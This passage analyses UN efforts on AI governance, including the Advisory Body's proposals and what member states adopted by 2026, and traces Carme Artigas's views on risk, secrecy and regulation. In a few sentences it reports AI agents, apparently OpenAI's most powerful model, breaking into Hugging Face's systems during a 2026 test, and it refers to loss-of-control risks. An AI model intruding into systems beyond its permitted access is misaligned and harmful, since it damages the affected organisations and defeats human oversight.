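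Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. This is hard to take literally, because the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. But the figure is close to the 118 countries that, according to the Advisory Body, took part in none of the seven initiatives it sampled. If Guterres meant something similar, the dialogue reached most of the countries whose exclusion had worried the body's members.

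The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the dialogue's remit. Despite its objections, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

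The sharpest division was over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the countries' statements, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be based on international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February, so the bloc's silence does not mean all its members reject basing AI on human rights law. But the statements in Geneva suggest that support for it was weaker among governments than the Advisory Body's consultations had implied.

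No decisions came out of the meeting, and the resolution had not called for any. In their summary, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
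- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These leave open who should pay and what companies must do, and few governments would reject any of them. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which several participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The EJIL analysis names access to AI as the theme most likely to produce actual commitments. The second Global Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

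### The call from Bridgetown

At the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, five weeks before the end of his term, Guterres co-hosted a summit on AI safety with Barbados. He called on member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year, along with more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

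These are largely the functions that the Advisory Body had put off in 2024. Even the interim report's "off-switches" returned, when Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to AI models in an emergency. But the summit could only call for these functions. Although the vote in February showed that a large majority in the General Assembly can overrule American objections, oversight of advanced models would achieve little without the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power.

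### The fund, the office and the rest

UN Secretary-General Guterres delivered the report on financing that the Compact had requested, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, on 2 July 2025. It aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", as Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* put it. The United Nations' progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks this step as completed, although the fund itself is not complete.

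In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is three times the upper end of the Advisory Body's annual estimate, though he may have meant a total for several years. In November the fund was still a proposal. During the UN's summit in September 2024, Google had announced $120 million for AI education and training, but through its own fund.

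Member states came closer to creating the AI office. The Compact asked for an office to take over the staff and work of the UN's technology envoy. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now does this under the same envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and leads the UN's work on AI financing. But it deals with digital technology in general, while the Advisory Body had wanted an office for AI alone. Resolution 79/325 also leaves the Secretary-General to find support for the panel and the dialogue across the whole UN system.

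| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What member states agreed | What operates in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30 to 50 experts; annual report, quarterly digests and special reports | 40 experts for three years; annual report and thematic briefs; civilian AI only | The Scientific Panel, with a preliminary report and thematic briefs |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year; voluntary sharing of incidents | One meeting a year of up to two days; no provision for incidents | The Global Dialogue, after one meeting; the next is in May 2027 |
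| AI standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, with debate on their quality | A call for standards organisations to work together | Standards bodies' own work; neither the Compact nor resolution 79/325 created an exchange |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres to train officials and share computing power and data | Encouragement for UN agencies to help within their existing mandates and budgets | Separate programmes of UN agencies |
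| Global fund for AI | $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions | A request for voluntary financing options | No fund; Guterres has reported on the options and called for $3 billion |
| Global AI data framework | Common definitions, standards for the origin of data, and model contracts | Encouragement to cooperate on high-quality datasets | Neither the Compact nor resolution 79/325 created a framework |
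| AI office | A small office in the UN Secretariat for AI alone | A request for a proposal for a wider digital office | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers AI among other subjects |

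## Artigas's views on AI governance and risk, 2023 to 2026

Artigas promoted the Advisory Body's proposals in interviews and at conferences while she co-chaired it, and she has kept speaking and writing about AI since. Much of what she says is also in the Body's reports, but on some subjects she has gone further than the 39 members did, or said something different.

### GPT-4 and the call for a pause, December 2023

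On her last day in government, Artigas told UN News that the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 had been a "Eureka" moment that made people realise how large the effects of AI could be and why the world needed some kind of global regulation. She said she had been worried a year or two earlier, when few people were discussing the subject, but that everyone could now see how pervasive AI was.

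The interviewer asked whether the experts who had called for a pause in AI research were right. Artigas thought the idea "a little bit naive" and wanted to accelerate research so that people could find solutions. Faster research only helps if safety research speeds up at least as much as research on making AI powerful. In July 2026, the Scientific Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, which suggests that safety research has not sped up enough.

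She was equally dismissive of the idea that robots will kill everyone. She said the "real existential risk" is that "we all become mad" because we can't believe what we see, hear or read. The term usually means a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Mass distrust is a serious harm, but it is hard to see how it could do either by itself, so Artigas was probably using the term to make a point about priorities.

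This was her own view, not the Advisory Body's. The interim report had said that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control". In an article signed a week before the interview, Artigas, Bremmer and two other members noted that some people focus on the end of humanity and others on present harms, but did not take sides. They also wanted the world to be able to respond to destabilising AI incidents as central banks respond to financial crises.

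Artigas said in the interview that this wave of AI differs from earlier ones because the technology "can continue evolving without human agency". People who fear losing control of AI would say much the same, but she immediately moved on to the effects on society and trust, and did not discuss whether humans could still stop such a technology.

### Three reasons to act globally, 2024

In May 2024 Artigas spoke at a congress in Lisbon. Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July* reports that she wanted to recommend a global fund for capacity-building because the gap between rich and poor countries was so wide. The final report proposed one. She later said that she didn't care whether the fund was inside or outside the UN, and that chips from Nvidia or spare capacity from cloud companies could be worth more than money.

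At the Geneva press conference in August, according to UN Geneva, she gave three reasons for governing AI globally:

- Equity: all countries should share the benefits and burdens of AI, and have room to experiment with their own approaches.
- Effectiveness: governance has to include countries that do not think alike, or they may compete by lowering their safety standards.
- Efficiency: a global approach can connect the efforts that already exist. Artigas counted seven new international initiatives in the first half of 2024 alone, compared with about three a year before 2023.

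The best reason to involve the whole world in AI governance is effectiveness. A group of like-minded countries can share computing power or avoid duplicate work, but it cannot stop a race against countries outside the group.

On 20 September, the day after the final report came out, Artigas distinguished governance from ethics on American television, in PBS's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024). She described ethics as how companies and governments should behave, and governance as whatever makes them behave that way. Regulation is one means, but market incentives, oversight boards and treaties can also work. She could therefore defend the EU's AI Act without asking everyone to copy it. "We cannot compete for safety," she said, though companies and countries could compete for customers and talent.

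She had been less modest about the AI Act in Santander earlier that month. Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024) reported her saying that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had followed the path Europe marked out. China is a poor example because its interim measures on AI services took effect about a year before the AI Act entered into force, although the European Commission had published its draft in 2021.

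Artigas sees governance as a way to get things right the first time, before anyone causes irreversible harm. She also expects it to help the industry, because people adopt technology they trust. Her example is medicine, where companies are highly regulated and very profitable, and where she would never take a pill that the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not approved. The argument is plausible for hospitals and carmakers, which need to know how a system might fail, but weaker for chatbots, which millions of people adopted before most governments had any rules for them.

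### Fairness, safety and secret research

Artigas complained in Geneva that the debate about risk had swung from fairness, meaning bias and discrimination by algorithms, to safety. She said the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 had moved the conversation, as if nobody worried about fairness any more. She wanted governance to deal with short-, medium- and long-term risks together. Her description fits the summits better than the experts in the Risk Global Pulse Check, who were far more concerned about inequality than about loss of control.

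Artigas was more insistent about the problem of secrecy. She said that for the first time, a technology was coming mostly from private research centres, which don't have to publish their findings, rather than from universities. This is not quite right, since AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor. But governments depend on AI companies for information about the most advanced systems, and she wanted continuous monitoring to hold those companies to account.

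In *Can AI be governed?*, a discussion recorded at Fortune's Global Forum in New York in November 2024, Artigas attributed companies' lead in AI to their control of data. She said that universities had the talent and the money but not the data, while companies already had a monopoly on data and were turning it into "a sort of monopoly of AI". She is probably wrong that universities had the money, given what the largest models cost. Her point about data explains why she wanted poorer countries to have their own datasets as well as computing power.

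In a Strategist article that year, *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, Artigas and her co-chair, Manyika, argue that uncertainty about AI "should not lead to inaction" and that a scientific panel's annual report could improve transparency. They do not mention companies' secrecy, criticise private laboratories or ask them to disclose anything. The final report did not give the proposed panel any right to companies' information either, so Artigas's demand goes beyond both texts.

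Her remedy was "meaningful openness", a compromise between publishing everything, which would reveal trade secrets, and publishing nothing. Outside auditors would examine particular uses of AI, especially high-risk ones. Such audits suit systems like those that screen job applicants, but a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to use. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during a test, and an audit of high-risk uses could easily have missed them.

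### The argument against an agency

As Secretary of State, Artigas had backed an international AI agency. By the time of the Lisbon congress, she no longer thought there was room for one and wanted a small coordination office instead. The congress took place four months before the advisory body's final report and before its last meeting, in Singapore.

She gave her reasons at the Fortune event, where she said that most international agencies deal with one field, such as health or labour, whereas AI affects all fields, so every existing UN agency will have to rethink its role. In her view, the world already has the Geneva Convention to govern AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) as a forum for intellectual property, so it does not need to invent new ones. She said it lacks coordination among these efforts and an overall view of them.

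Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international...*, reported Artigas as saying that a new body would require a huge reorganisation. In the recording, however, she says that AI itself forces the existing agencies to change, whether or not a new one is created. On that account, the need to reorganise is not an argument against a new agency.

The Carnegie Endowment had similarly concluded in March 2024 that the challenges were too varied, and the geopolitics too complicated, for any global body to handle alone.

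Artigas is right about intellectual property. WIPO has staff, member states and treaties that it can apply to AI, and so does the International Labour Organization for AI's effects on work. Defence is a harder case. The Geneva Conventions protect civilians and prisoners whatever weapons an army uses, but they date from 1949 and contain no specific rules for machines that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed those machines under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Artigas told PBS that she hoped for a treaty banning autonomous weapons in 2026, which would hardly be necessary if existing law were enough.

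Several other risks of advanced AI have no comparable home:

- **Loss of control.** No UN agency has the job of checking whether people can still contain or shut down the most capable systems.
- **Dangerous models before release.** Elizabeth Kelly, who then directed the US AI Safety Institute, told the same audience that her staff had tested a new Anthropic model before its release. They could do so because the company had agreed to it.
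- **Serious incidents.** The Global Dialogue has no provision for reporting them, even voluntarily.
- **Concentrated power.** There is no world competition authority to deal with the monopolies that Artigas described.

Artigas had acknowledged part of this problem in September, when she told PBS that the world did not yet have a multilateral platform for working together on safety. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue now provide a place to discuss safety, but neither can inspect a model or investigate an incident. Better coordination between WIPO and the International Labour Organization would not help, because neither deals with loss of control.

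The observation that AI affects every field is a good argument against a single agency for all of AI, but not against one for the few most advanced systems, which only a handful of companies can build. The final report allowed for such an agency if AI became dangerous enough. Artigas did not mention that exception in New York, and her argument as she stated it there would apply however dangerous AI became.

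*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues for a new treaty. It describes advanced AI as possibly the most powerful technology humans will ever create, and one that poses unprecedented global challenges. If so, treaties written for other purposes are unlikely to cover those challenges. A framework convention sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. According to feedback in the final report, an agency would have nothing to enforce until states had treaty obligations, which a framework convention could supply.

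Artigas is closer to this position than her opposition to an agency suggests. At the Fortune event she also called for a global framework for risk, so that what counts as a risk in one country counts as a risk in another. Someone would have to write that framework and keep it up to date. But she did not want the UN to become a global regulator, and the FDA, her model of trustworthy oversight, has no international equivalent.

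Her more modest plan could almost certainly be carried out sooner than a plan for an agency with powers of inspection. She told the audience that the recommendations would become obsolete unless governments carried them out within a year, and that she expected at least the panel and the dialogue by then. The General Assembly created both within nine months, but the panel did not meet until March 2026, nearly sixteen months after she spoke. Guterres told its members that they did not "start from zero", thanks to the Advisory Body, according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity* (2026).

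### The alarm of September 2026

According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *UN AI Advisor Warns of Risks* (2026), Artigas named two major risks at a conference in Oleiros, north-western Spain, in May 2026: technologies that simulate humans, and the sale of neural data, meaning recordings of brain activity. Her concern about simulated humans is part of her older worry about trust. Neural data was a newer theme for her, and narrower than any risk on the Advisory Body's list.

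By September public concern had shifted to the risk of losing control of AI. In *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic*, Frisach (2026) recounted that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the fear of AI "out of control", putting the chance that it would end humanity at 10%. The chief executives of several companies were calling for a halt. According to Frisach, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's most powerful model had shaken them most. Artigas discussed the alarm on 14 September on *Cafè d'idees*, a Catalan programme of the public broadcaster RTVE.

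That evening elDiario.es published Artigas's article *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (2026). The sarcastic title means "AI has fallen out of a cherry tree", a Spanish idiom for being naive enough to be surprised by what everyone else knows. Artigas argued that the AI industry had known about its own risks for years and had spent that time avoiding supervision.

The first half of the accusation is easy to support, because leading AI companies had warned publicly about their own technology since at least 2023. The second half needs some qualification, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an international body in 2023, and Kelly's institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and calling for a regulator that does not exist does not bind it to anything. Artigas has a strong case if supervision means an authority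 that can refuse a company permission.

Artigas had earlier been milder about the companies. On PBS in 2024 she called them "very, very responsible", though she added that they needed to improve their products. A month before, she had denied that they had too many seats on the Advisory Body. She needed their cooperation as co-chair, which may explain some of the politeness. She had already criticised their secrecy and their monopolies in 2024, so her tone has changed more than her views.

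### Europe and the energy companies, October 2026

Artigas is now a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, where she was already a senior fellow in November 2024. She is also an operating partner at the investment firm Nazca Capital and chairs its technology committee. Both posts appear in Agenda Pública's *El gran derecho amenazado por la IA* (2026), an interview from the Foro La Toja conference in Galicia. A biography from the start-up conference South Summit also lists a fellowship at ADIA Lab.

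Artigas told Agenda Pública that the great right AI threatens is the freedom to form one's own opinion. This develops the fear she expressed in 2023 that people would no longer know what to believe. It also fits her preference for existing law, since international human rights law already protects the right to hold opinions without interference. But human rights treaties bind states, and companies own most of the systems that might shape people's opinions.

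Artigas also argued that Europe can regulate technology companies even though it depends on their models and infrastructure. "We depend on the energy companies and we also regulate them," she said. A month earlier, Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, had defended European regulation in laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). Ribera warned of concentrated economic power and saw regulation as a way to identify problems with AI quickly.

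The comparison shows that a country can regulate a company it depends on, but it is less reassuring about how well that works. An electricity company cannot move its power stations and cables out of the country that regulates it, whereas an American AI company can run its models from abroad and delay or withhold them if it dislikes European rules. The closer parallel is Gazprom, the Russian gas company, which accepted binding commitments under EU competition law in 2018 but still cut off several member states in 2022.

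AI companies, however, have commercial reasons to stay. Artigas had pointed out in New York that the huge investment in AI can pay off only if people adopt it worldwide, which gives a market as large as the EU some bargaining power. Besides rules, she wanted the EU to decide which parts of the AI value chain (the steps from electricity and chips to finished products) it should control itself, and she singled out energy and industrial data. Controlling these would give Europe something that AI companies need, though it would still need a source for the most advanced models.

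### Loss of control

It is unclear whether the events of 2026 changed Artigas's mind about losing control of AI. Her most direct statement is still from December 2023, when she dismissed the idea of a robot Armageddon. The September article accuses companies of avoiding supervision, but this doesn't show that she expects their systems to escape it, and in the October interview she again put people's opinions first.

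If the risks the industry had known about for years include loss of control, some of its members took that danger more seriously in 2023 than Artigas did. The attack on Hugging Face also fits neither side of the contrast she drew that year between an Armageddon and people no longer being able to believe what they see or read. It was closer to the kind of failure she pointed to, but did not explore, in her remarks about "human agency".
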